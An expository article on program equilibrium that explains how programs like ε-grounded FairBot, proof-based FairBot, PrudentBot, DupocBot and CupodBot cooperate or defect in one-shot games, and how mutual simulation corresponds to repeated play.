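Like tit for tat, the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with players who would cooperate anyway. Against CooperateBot it earns 3 when it could have earned 5, which Filan considers a serious drawback. Oesterheld replied that people regard tit for tat as reasonable even though it does the same, at least against opponents who are likely to be strategic. But he acknowledged that a player in a repeated game who suspects that the other side isn't paying attention can defect once, perhaps in round 20, and see what happens. The ε-grounded FairBot can't test its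 opponent this way because it makes only one real move.

### One simulation at a time

The construction leaves out many strategies because each copy can run only one simulation. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. A program following this rule would need two simulations, one to find its opponent's last move and one to find its own. Grim trigger depends on whether the opponent has ever defected, but a simulation returns only one action, without the moves further down the chain.

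Most of the strategies that overtook tit for tat in later tournaments also need more information. The lookup table that won Harper and colleagues' tournament uses six earlier moves, and even the simple strategy that came tenth depends on its own last move.

A second simulation causes trouble because some branches stop, but the others multiply faster. Suppose each copy runs two simulations with probability 1 − ε and none otherwise. With ε at 0.01, a program starts 1.98 simulations on average, those start an average of 3.92 more between them, and by the tenth level the average is over 900.

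Cooper and colleagues worked out how often such a program would finish. Call the probability f. The program finishes at once with probability ε. Otherwise both of its simulations have to finish, which happens with probability f². So

f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

This equation has two solutions, f = 1 and f = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the program finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.01 that is about 1%, so the program would almost always run forever. A larger ε would fix this, but a program that cooperates outright more than half the time hardly responds to its opponent.

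The same difficulty arises with three players, since the obvious program would simulate both of its opponents. Sometimes simulating one of them is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives one point to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps two points for itself. Each player gets 3 points if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4.

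In this game, each program can pick one of the other two at random, simulate it and copy the result. Suppose the first player defects with probability q. Each of the others then defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it simulated either the first player or the third player, which was copying the first. The first player loses one point each time another player defects and gains one point when it defects itself. With two others copying, defection is unprofitable as long as ε is at most 1/3.

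This works because defecting punishes everybody, so nobody has to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues also give a game in which players do need to know. Players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 points to all three players and keeping 8 for themselves. Player 1 cannot gain anything by its own choice, but it can move 3 points from player 2 to player 3, or the reverse. A defector gains 5 points, so deterring it requires both the other player's defection, which takes 3 points from the defector, and player 1's penalty of another 3.

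Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or it may have simulated player 3 and be punishing player 3's defection. If player 1 guesses wrong, it takes points from the player who was enforcing cooperation and gives them to the one who broke it. Cooper and colleagues show that no way of splitting player 1's single simulation between players 2 and 3 solves the problem. They later avoided the problem with programs that coordinate the point at which their simulations stop, which lets each program run several simulations and look further back.

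### The cost of a small ε

For the ordinary two-player dilemma, one simulation per copy is enough, and an ε of 1/3 would keep the average chain to two simulations. A smaller ε is useful because it reduces losses to programs that defect.

| ε | Average simulations per chain | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
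| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.999 | 1.004 |

In each row below the first, the loss to DefectBot is smaller but the chain is several times longer. The long chains arise only when the opponent also simulates. A game against DefectBot never takes more than one simulation, so the program runs the extra simulations mainly when it meets other cooperative programs.

Long chains can also prevent cooperation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result, but defects if no result arrives in time. BudgetBot would cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot if the simulation finished. If the chain is too long, BudgetBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot will usually simulate that defection and defect as well. Mutual defection becomes more likely as ε gets smaller.

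In the 2026 interview, Filan called the long back-and-forth wasteful, since two copies of the program will cooperate however long it gets. He contrasted it with the proof-based approach, where finding the proof doesn't take longer as some parameter shrinks. Oesterheld agreed that the naive version wastes effort, but suggested that a clever compiler could avoid most of the waste.

Such a compiler would look at both programs before running them. If it recognised two ε-grounded πBots, it could draw the chain's length at random from the right distribution, take the opening move of whichever program comes last, and apply the two programs' responses in turn, without any program running another. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it could simply output "cooperate," because the opening move is always cooperation and each response copies it.

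Filan pointed out that this amounts to checking for some proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said the compiler would need to check for only a few specific kinds, much as existing compilers recognise particular patterns they can speed up, and wouldn't need a general proof search. The shortcut still requires code that the compiler can analyse. If the opponent is a large neural network that runs its own simulations, a compiler may not be able to determine what it will do, and the ε-grounded FairBot would have to run the whole chain of simulations.

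## When mutual simulation is equivalent to repetition

When each copy runs one simulation, the ε-grounded FairBot reproduces only a small part of repeated play. Strategies with longer memories need a single history that both players can see.

### One simulation on a screen

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that gives two AI agents a history of play before they play a single prisoner's dilemma. The device uses both agents' source code to simulate them playing each other, then shows them the result. The agents then make their real moves, and only those moves earn payoffs.

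An agent that watches a simulation of the game before playing could choose to cooperate on the condition that the other agent cooperated in the simulation. But it knows that it is in the real game, because the simulated agents had no simulation to watch. Nobody will respond to its move, so it earns more by defecting, whatever it saw. Mutual defection therefore remains the only equilibrium outcome. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which only the second round counts.

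### Simulations inside simulations

Suppose the simulated agents have the device too. Before they move, they watch a simulation of their own encounter, in which the agents also have the device, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, each attempt to start a simulation succeeds with a probability p slightly below 1, say 0.99.

If the first two attempts succeed and the third fails, the game goes as follows:

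1. The agents in the deepest simulation have nothing to watch, so they move immediately.
2. The agents one level up see that pair of moves and then make their own.
3. The real agents see both pairs of moves and then make theirs, which determine the payoffs.

The last simulation to start is the first to finish, and its agents are in the same position as players in the first round of a repeated game.

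A real agent that has watched two simulations can no longer tell that it is real, because it might itself be in a simulation that another pair of agents is waiting to see. Kovarik and colleagues assume that simulated agents care only about payoffs in the real game, so a simulated agent cares about its move only because of how it affects the agents watching.

Suppose both agents use grim trigger, cooperating unless the other agent has defected in a simulation they have watched. They then cooperate at every level, and the real agents earn 3 each. If one of them considers defecting, there is a probability of 1 − p that its game is real, in which case it earns 5. Otherwise, the agents above see the defection, the other agent defects from then on, and the real copy of the defector earns at most 1. On average, defecting earns at most

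5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p ≥ 1/2, the same threshold δ must meet for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in the repeated game. When p is 0.99, defecting earns at most 1.04.

### Why the two games match

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the equivalence between mutual simulation and repetition is exact and holds for any game with any number of players. Their proof uses a third game as an intermediate step, a repeated game in which only the last round determines the payoffs.

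In an ordinary repeated game with continuation probability p, the chance of reaching round n is pⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying the total payoff by 1 − p puts it on a per-round scale, so round n has a weight of pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). Suppose instead that only the last round counts, and that the players don't know which round will be the last. Round n is the last with probability pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p), which equals its weight in the ordinary game. Any given strategies therefore have the same expected payoff on this scale under both rules.

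The repeated game in which only the last round's payoffs count is equivalent to the simulation game. Chance decides after each round whether the repeated game continues, whereas in the simulation game it sets the number of levels before anyone moves. This difference doesn't matter to the players, because in both games they see all the earlier moves but don't know whether more will follow.

The repeated game and the simulation game therefore have the same equilibria, and theorems about one carry over to the other. By the folk theorem, if p is high enough, any feasible average payoffs are an equilibrium outcome as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. These outcomes include mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium.

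### The agent's own point of view

The proof compares strategies from the viewpoint of someone choosing before the game. But an agent in the middle of the game has to judge how likely it is to be real rather than simulated, and philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember having woken before. If the agent's best choice depended on how that dispute is resolved, the case for cooperating might depend on it too.

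Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the proposed methods agree in this game. The disputes arise when someone can face the same decision twice with exactly the same information. That can't happen here, because an agent knows how many simulations it has watched before it moves, and only one level of the game has that number beneath it. Whatever that number is, the agent's own game is real with probability 1 − p and n levels down from reality with probability pⁿ(1 − p). A player in a repeated game would assign the same probabilities to the current round being the last and to the game lasting exactly n more rounds.

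In the simulation game, an agent cooperates because others may see its move and respond. Douglas Hofstadter gave a different argument, which he called superrationality, that an agent should cooperate with a similar opponent because the two will probably choose alike. His argument depends on a disputed view of rational choice, while the reason for cooperating in the simulation game does not.

The reasoning fails if an agent can tell that it is not in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in which it clearly cannot. Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did too. Both authorise Cecile, whom they trust, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each sends her a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs a new one. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her computer and donates the amounts from the top level. The programs receive only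 numbers, so they cannot distinguish the real run from the simulated ones. If the programs instead had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. The more an agent interacts with the outside world, the harder its situation is likely to be to simulate.

### Sharing random numbers instead of a device

Cooper and colleagues designed programs, called correlated ε-grounded πBots, that do not use Cecile. Each program receives the other programs' code and the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1.

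Each program looks for the first number on the list that is below ε. The position of that number is the program's "time step" in an imaginary repeated game. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins

0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, …

The fourth number, 0.04, is the first below 0.1, so every program is on time step 4 and needs the moves from the first three steps. To find the moves on step 1, each program deletes the first three numbers and runs all the programs, including itself, on the list that starts with 0.04. Because 0.04 is below 0.1, they make their opening moves. Deleting two numbers instead gives the moves on step 2, and deleting one gives those on step 3. Each program then applies its strategy to this history and outputs its real move.

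A program cannot detect whether numbers have been deleted from its list, so it cannot determine whether it is being simulated. The simulations always end, because each deletion brings the programs closer to the 0.04. Each program can therefore safely run several simulations, which the basic ε-grounded programs could not. This allows grim trigger, "win-stay, lose-shift" and strategies that look back many rounds, with any number of players.

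The programs would repeat a lot of work if they ran every simulation from scratch. With two players on time step 21, each program would start about 3.5 billion simulations, of which only 40 are different. Cooper and colleagues show that the average running time is infinite when ε is small, but that storing and reusing results makes it finite and keeps it from growing faster than a fixed power of 1/ε.

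They also prove that if all the programs, except perhaps one, are of this kind and use the same ε, each player's average payoff in the single game equals its average payoff per round in a repeated game that stops with probability ε after each round. The exception can be any program that finishes against the others, because its behavior on each time step amounts to a strategy for the repeated game. A programmer therefore cannot gain by switching to a different program unless the corresponding strategy would gain in repeated play.

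A folk theorem follows. If ε is small enough, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets more than the others could limit it to.

The correspondence requires close coordination, which Oesterheld described to Filan as the drawback of the improvement over his original programs. If the programs use slightly different values of ε, they still finish, but their play is no longer equivalent to one repeated game. They must also agree to punish any program that uses private random numbers to make choices, since the others cannot reproduce those choices in their simulations. Filan thought this would be hard to coordinate on, because a programmer might reasonably regard private randomness as nobody else's business. Oesterheld agreed that private randomness could be harmless in some games, but not if, for example, a thief uses it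 to decide which of twenty resources to steal.

### Three pirates

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own in its simulations. Each program still simulates a complete repeated game, but the games differ from program to program. Cooper and colleagues use an example to show what can go wrong. Three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

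- If all three cooperate, they get 10 pieces each.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire a lawyer, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. (If several defect, the two with the lowest numbers get 14 each.)
- If one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation. Each submits a program that cooperates until someone deviates in the imagined history and then hires a lawyer. In the corresponding repeated game, a defector gains 4 pieces once and loses 1 in every later round. There are (1 − ε)/ε later rounds on average, so defecting yields no net gain on average if ε is at most 1/5.

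The punishment works only if both of the other pirates hire a lawyer, and without a shared list, pirate 1 can exploit this. Its program looks at the number just after the first one below ε, defects if that number is below 3/4, and otherwise cooperates. The other programs never delete enough numbers to remove that number, so within a single program's simulations, pirate 1 either defects on every time step or cooperates on every one. Pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 in pirate 2's simulations, in pirate 3's simulations, and in the real game, independently in each.

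Even if the other two hire a lawyer whenever they see a defection, both do so with a probability of only 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. In the remaining 7/16 of games, it gets 14 three-quarters of the time and 10 otherwise, for an average of 13. Its overall average is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66.

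Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, full cooperation among the pirates is impossible for any programs that can get information about each other only by running each other. The result excludes programs that deter deviations by running forever. They prove it by analyzing how many levels deep each program's simulations go, a number that varies at random.

Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose it defects whenever it gets that deep. Another pirate can notice only if its simulations go at least one level deeper. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 2 has to notice at least three-quarters of the time to make defection unprofitable, so it must reach depth t + 1 that often. But pirate 2 could then defect whenever it reaches that depth, and to deter it, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t + 2 at least three-quarters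 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

Private randomness can also cause problems with two players. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. Suppose player 2's program simulates nobody, and player 1 simulates it once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 is fair. Player 2 then does best to be greedy a quarter of the time, which earns it $2.25 on average instead of $2. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 does best to be fair every time. Player 1 can safely run both because player 2's program starts no simulations.

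### When separate simulations are enough

Shared randomness matters less when payoffs are what Cooper and colleagues call additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's move. The average payoff then depends on how often each player makes each move, but not on which moves happen together. For these games, they prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. It covers all payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, again provided that each player gets more than the others could hold it down to.

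The donation game qualifies for this equivalence because each player's payoff is the benefit from the other's move minus the cost of its own. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 does not qualify, because the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. The pirates' game is an extreme case of this dependence, since one lawyer is useless without a second.

The separable games include the three-player game from the previous section, in which player 1 has to punish whoever defected first. Programs that see the whole imagined history can tell who that was. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q on average. Each of the other two players sees the defection with probability at least q(1 − ε) and then takes 3 points from player 2. Defecting is therefore unprofitable if 5 ≤ 6(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 1/6. The two punishments often won't happen in the same game, but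 the average losses still add up.

### Repetition and transparency compared

Although the two games have the same equilibria, they make different practical demands.

| | Repetition | Simulation of an open program |
|---|---|---|
| **What players must observe** | Past moves | Runnable code, or a joint simulation |
| **What they must trust** | They will probably meet again | The code they see is the code that plays, and it can't tell when it is real |
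| **A known last round or maximum depth** | Cooperation unravels | Cooperation unravels |
| **Cost** | Many real rounds, little computation | One real round, many simulated ones |
| **Unequal equilibria** | Many | As many with shared randomness, fewer without |

Unlike simulation, repetition doesn't require access to the other player's program, so it also works for people and for programs with secret code. The benefits of simulation are less certain when only one player can simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovarík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies such games and shows that simulation lets both players do better in some of them but leaves both strictly worse off in others.

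Verifying that an agent runs the code it shows is partly an engineering problem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points to confidential virtual machines, which protect a running program and can certify to outsiders what is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that such a certificate is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what the certified code is. This is a serious obstacle for proprietary agents, but not in a program game, where everyone has the code and only needs to know that it is the code being run.

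The players may also have to trust whoever runs the joint simulation or supplies the random numbers. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might let the players run the simulation together. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each programmer could include a string of random bits, which the programs could combine to generate a shared list. No programmer could bias the result as long as the others chose their bits at random.

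A cap on the number of simulations has the same effect as a known last round. Kovarik and colleagues calculate that a joint-simulation device that runs at most three simulations, with each attempt succeeding with probability 0.8, is equivalent to a four-round game with round weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. An agent that has watched three simulations knows that it is real, so it defects, and by backward induction agents also defect in every earlier round.

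An uncertain limit need not have this effect. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a human operator who must pull a lever for each simulation and will lose patience at some unpredictable point. Random lists generated from finite bit strings do have a maximum time step, but Cooper and colleagues hope that finding and exploiting it would take too much computation if the strings are long.

This weakness belongs to simulation, not to transparency in general. CliqueBot compares texts and never simulates. As Duclaux and colleagues explain, two proof-based FairBots with a limited search cooperate with each other, provided the limit is large enough. They do not need an endless series of proofs about proofs, which would exceed any limit on length.

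The amount of computation depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger needs a p of only 1/2, which means one simulation on average. The pirates need to simulate an average of at least four earlier time steps, with three programs at each step. These numbers are small, but a single simulation could require a lot of computation if the agent is a large AI system that takes hours to reach a decision.

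Both settings also allow many unequal outcomes. Kovarik and colleagues mention a version of grim trigger that requires one agent to cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by ten. With p at 0.99, the favoured agent earns about 3.2 on average and the other about 2.7. The folk theorem permits much more unequal outcomes, with one player earning barely more than 1 and the other nearly 4.33. Oesterheld told Filan that he had "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems for this reason, although game theorists often treat them as good news.

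Kovarik and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect that people would hand their decisions to agents that others can simulate only by choice, and only if they expected to end up better off. This should rule out outcomes that are worse for someone than playing without simulation. But without simulation, both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect and get 1 each, so a player would have a reason to agree even if they expected only 1.1 while the other got more than 4.

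## Niceness when neither program moves first

Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect. In a one-shot game neither program moves first, so this definition doesn't distinguish between programs. But programs that reason about each other have to stop reasoning at some point, and the action they choose then matters as much as the opening move in repeated play.

### The action that ends the chain

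The ε clause in the ε-grounded FairBot makes it act without running its opponent, and corresponds to tit for tat's opening move. In Oesterheld's pseudocode, the clause returns "cooperate." If it returned "defect" instead, the program would correspond to a tit for tat that opens with a defection.

Two programs with the defecting clause always defect against each other, because every copy repeats the innermost copy's defection.

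If one program has the cooperative clause and the other the defecting one, the result depends on whose copy ends the chain. Let a be the probability that the program with the cooperative clause cooperates, and b the probability that the other does. With ε = 0.01 for both,

a = 0.01 + 0.99b and b = 0.99a,

which gives a ≈ 0.503 and b ≈ 0.497. Each program cooperates about half the time. The two real programs run separate chains, so their moves are independent and each of the four possible outcomes occurs in about a quarter of games. Both programs average about 2.25 points.

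The table shows the row program's average payoff when ε is 0.01.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Cooperative clause | Defecting clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative clause** | 3 | 0.99 | 3 | 2.24 |
| **Defecting clause** | 3.02 | 1 | 2.26 | 1 |

The defecting clause raises a program's score by 0.01 or 0.02 points against programs that ignore their input. It lowers the score by 0.74 points against a copying program with the cooperative clause and by 1.24 against one with the defecting clause. Two programs with the defecting clause are not in equilibrium, because either programmer could switch to CooperateBot and score 2.97 instead of 1.

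### How two proof-based FairBots cooperate

The proof-based FairBot has no ε clause. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that one would expect two of them to defect because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before cooperating itself, and neither has a clause for taking a "leap of faith." In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the proof search would run out and the program would defect.

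The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S. This would be trivial if a system could prove that conditional for every statement, but as Filan points out in his interview with Oesterheld, no such system can prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

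Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
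3. The system can prove step 2 from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B."
4. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

Critch and colleagues explain step 3 with a sentence that refers to itself, which avoids an endless series of proofs about proofs: "If this sentence is provable, the programs will cooperate." Suppose the sentence is provable. The system can then also prove that it is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with the sentence itself gives a proof that the programs cooperate, which the programs find, and so they cooperate. So if the sentence is provable, the programs cooperate. That is what the sentence states, so we have proved it, and the programs cooperate.

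Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft. They add that the two FairBots still cooperate even if they use incompatible formal systems, such as one that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent and one that assumes it is inconsistent.

### Proving cooperation or proving defection

This argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests renaming the actions A and B. A program that outputs A if it can prove that its opponent outputs A, and otherwise outputs B, will output A against a copy of itself, so both copies will defect if A means "defect."

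Critch and colleagues study a program of this kind called CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection." When two CupodBots meet and their search limits are large enough, each finds a proof that the other will defect, and both defect. This happens even though CupodBot appears nicer than DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), the FairBot with a limited search. CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, and it cooperates when its search finds nothing.

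Programs that search for proofs get their cooperative default from what they try to prove. The action they take after a failed search is a poor guide to that default, because two copies that search long enough never take it. Filan compares the proofs to self-fulfilling prophecies, and a programmer has to set up the one that leads to cooperation.

Two organisations might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. Critch and colleagues warn that if each would defect as soon as it could predict that the other would, letting them inspect each other's rules could lead both to defect. They suggest that, before becoming more open, such organisations adopt a policy more like DupocBot's and cooperate once they know the other side will.

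The outcome when DupocBot meets CupodBot was at first an open question. Duclaux and colleagues later showed that when the two programs have equal search limits, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot earns 5 and CupodBot earns 0.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code. As Critch and colleagues noticed, this symmetry does not prove that the two programs take opposite actions, because the swap does not extend to the proof checker. The checker might handle the two words differently, so one program's search might succeed where the other's runs out. If the programs did have to take opposite actions, DupocBot would be the one defecting, since it never cooperates with a defector.

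Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. Its axiom about them states that one equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the actions throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. (They also had to construct names for programs that change under the swap, since an ordinary code number would stay the same.)

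DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, while CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping cooperation and defection turns one statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect, which is impossible if the proof system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The result holds at every search limit, and the proof assistant Lean has verified it.

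### Programs that cooperate with everyone

Tit for tat and both FairBots cooperate with CooperateBot, which Barasz and colleagues consider a serious fault. They give the example of a person with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is equivalent to CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return. In the post announcing their paper, they add that an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it. They make an exception for things whose welfare the agent cares about, because the payoffs may then no longer form a prisoner's dilemma.

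PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and earns 5 points. PrudentBot still cooperates with the proof-based FairBot and with copies of itself.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts towards some third program, in this case DefectBot, to tell CooperateBot from FairBot. Both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so their actions towards it don't distinguish them. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, and decides only on the basis of what it can prove about its opponent's action towards it, also cooperates with CooperateBot.

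PrudentBot also needs a proof system stronger than Peano arithmetic to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To predict this, PrudentBot must prove that Peano arithmetic contains no such proof. Doing so would show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

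PrudentBot therefore uses PA+1 for this check, which is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

Programmers who submit different PrudentBots may have to coordinate on their proof systems. Two PrudentBots can cooperate only if the system each uses for the DefectBot check can prove the consistency of the system the other uses to look for cooperation. A PrudentBot using PA and PA+1 therefore fails to cooperate with one using PA+1 and PA+2, where PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. One remedy, suggested in the discussion of the post by Barasz and colleagues, is to use PA to look for cooperation and a much stronger system, such as PA+100, for the DefectBot check.

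Oesterheld suggests a simpler check for a simulating program such as the ε-grounded FairBot, which could defect if its opponent never reads FairBot's code. He thinks such checks could help in a tournament but finds them unsatisfying, because each one detects only a specific kind of CooperateBot.

### When CooperateBot is a test

Oesterheld also gives a reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. A programmer could choose at random from a list of programs that begins with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that seems to be playing CooperateBot might then be in a simulation run by the second program.

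Suppose each program on the list is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it. Defecting against one of them gains 2 points if that program is the opponent, but loses 3 if the next one is. Defecting therefore doesn't raise the expected score if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3, which is the same bound as for the ε-grounded FairBot.

PrudentBot does badly against such a list. It exploits CooperateBot, but it and every later program on the list defect against each other. One commenter on the post by Barasz and colleagues replied that this is acceptable unless the testing programs outnumber CooperateBots. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, PrudentBot scores the same as it would by always cooperating when the two are equally common, because it gains 2 points against each CooperateBot and loses 2 against each tester.

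Programs that test their opponents can survive in a mixed population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Among these eight, TitForTatBot cooperates with a program if and only if that program cooperates with CooperateBot. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, usually with DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot coexisting. The programs that exploited CooperateBot died out, partly because DupocBot also defected against them.

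Filan objected that people do submit naive programs to tournaments and it makes sense to exploit them. Oesterheld agreed that this was mostly right for tournaments. He guessed that perhaps 30% of entries would fundamentally not work, while very few would belong to an elaborate testing scheme. He would be more suspicious of a CooperateBot written by someone who had published on program equilibrium. A program could take the author into account if it knew who that was. Filan worried, however, that programmers would write this check in different ways and the added complexity would make their programs harder to prove things about.

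### Testing an opponent in a single game

In repeated play, a player can test an apparent CooperateBot by defecting once, as TESTER did in Axelrod's second tournament. Against tit for tat, the player usually loses only one point by doing this. Against a real CooperateBot, the player gains 2 points immediately and learns that it can gain another 2 in every later round by defecting. The test loses many points mainly against unforgiving opponents such as grim trigger.

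A one-shot program has to work out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. This is hard to define because the program takes only one action. If it cooperates, then "this program defects" is false, and in ordinary logic an if-then statement with a false condition is true regardless of its conclusion.

The wording of the test matters too. Filan and Oesterheld considered a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent will defect." It cooperates with its own copy, but it also cooperates with DefectBot, which always defects, so it scores 0 in that game.

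Filan suggested that a program could instead first try to prove "if I defect, my opponent will cooperate," and defect if it succeeds. Finding the proof makes the program defect, so the condition is true, which avoids the problem with false conditions. The program would exploit CooperateBot, but Oesterheld suspected that it would have trouble cooperating with a copy of itself. It would need to prove that the copy's search for a way to exploit it fails. PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system to deal with the same difficulty.

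It is also unclear how to carry out the test by simulation. Running the opponent against DefectBot shows only how the opponent treats DefectBot, whose code differs from the program's own. Filan considered changing the program's stored output in the computer's memory during the simulation, but thought this was a hack and might not be the right test. Oesterheld noted that the question would be clearer if programs could run each other but not read each other's code. A program could then replace its own answer with "defect" whenever the simulated opponent called it.

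PrudentBot avoids the question by checking how its opponent treats DefectBot, but this check can mislead it. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with any program it can prove cooperates with FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, so it could defect against JustBot and still receive JustBot's cooperation. But JustBot passes PrudentBot's check because it defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates and earns 3 instead of 5.

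## Retaliation without a next round

In repeated play, a player who defects against tit for tat gets 5 points in that round and is punished in the next. The threat of retaliation therefore works only if the game is likely enough to continue. A program in a one-shot game can't retaliate later, but it can make its move depend on the opponent's code, so it can punish a defection in the same round.

### A penalty in the same move

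A programmer who switches from CliqueBot to DefectBot against another CliqueBot doesn't get the temptation payoff of 5 even once. Duclaux and colleagues note that deviating is unprofitable with any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, because the deviator gets at most P, which is less than R. Cooperation between CliqueBots therefore doesn't depend on the chance of future rounds.

CliqueBot is roughly the one-shot version of grim trigger, and the ε-grounded FairBot is the one-shot version of tit for tat.

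| Strategy | What triggers punishment | Punishment | When it deters defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Any past defection | Defection in every later round | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| CliqueBot | Any difference in the text | Certain defection | Always |
| Tit for tat | A defection in the last round | One defection | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | A defection in the simulation | A defection in the real game | ε ≤ 1/3 |

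The analogy between grim trigger and CliqueBot is the looser of the two. Grim trigger cooperates forever with a player who always cooperates, whereas CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot's text differs from its own. The proof-based FairBot defects less indiscriminately and still needs no threshold. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Its opponent therefore either cooperates and earns at most 3, or defects and earns 1.

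### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz showed that the same kind of punishment works in any game with finitely many players and moves. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to (1 in the prisoner's dilemma). He proved that the payoffs available in program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player at least their threat point.

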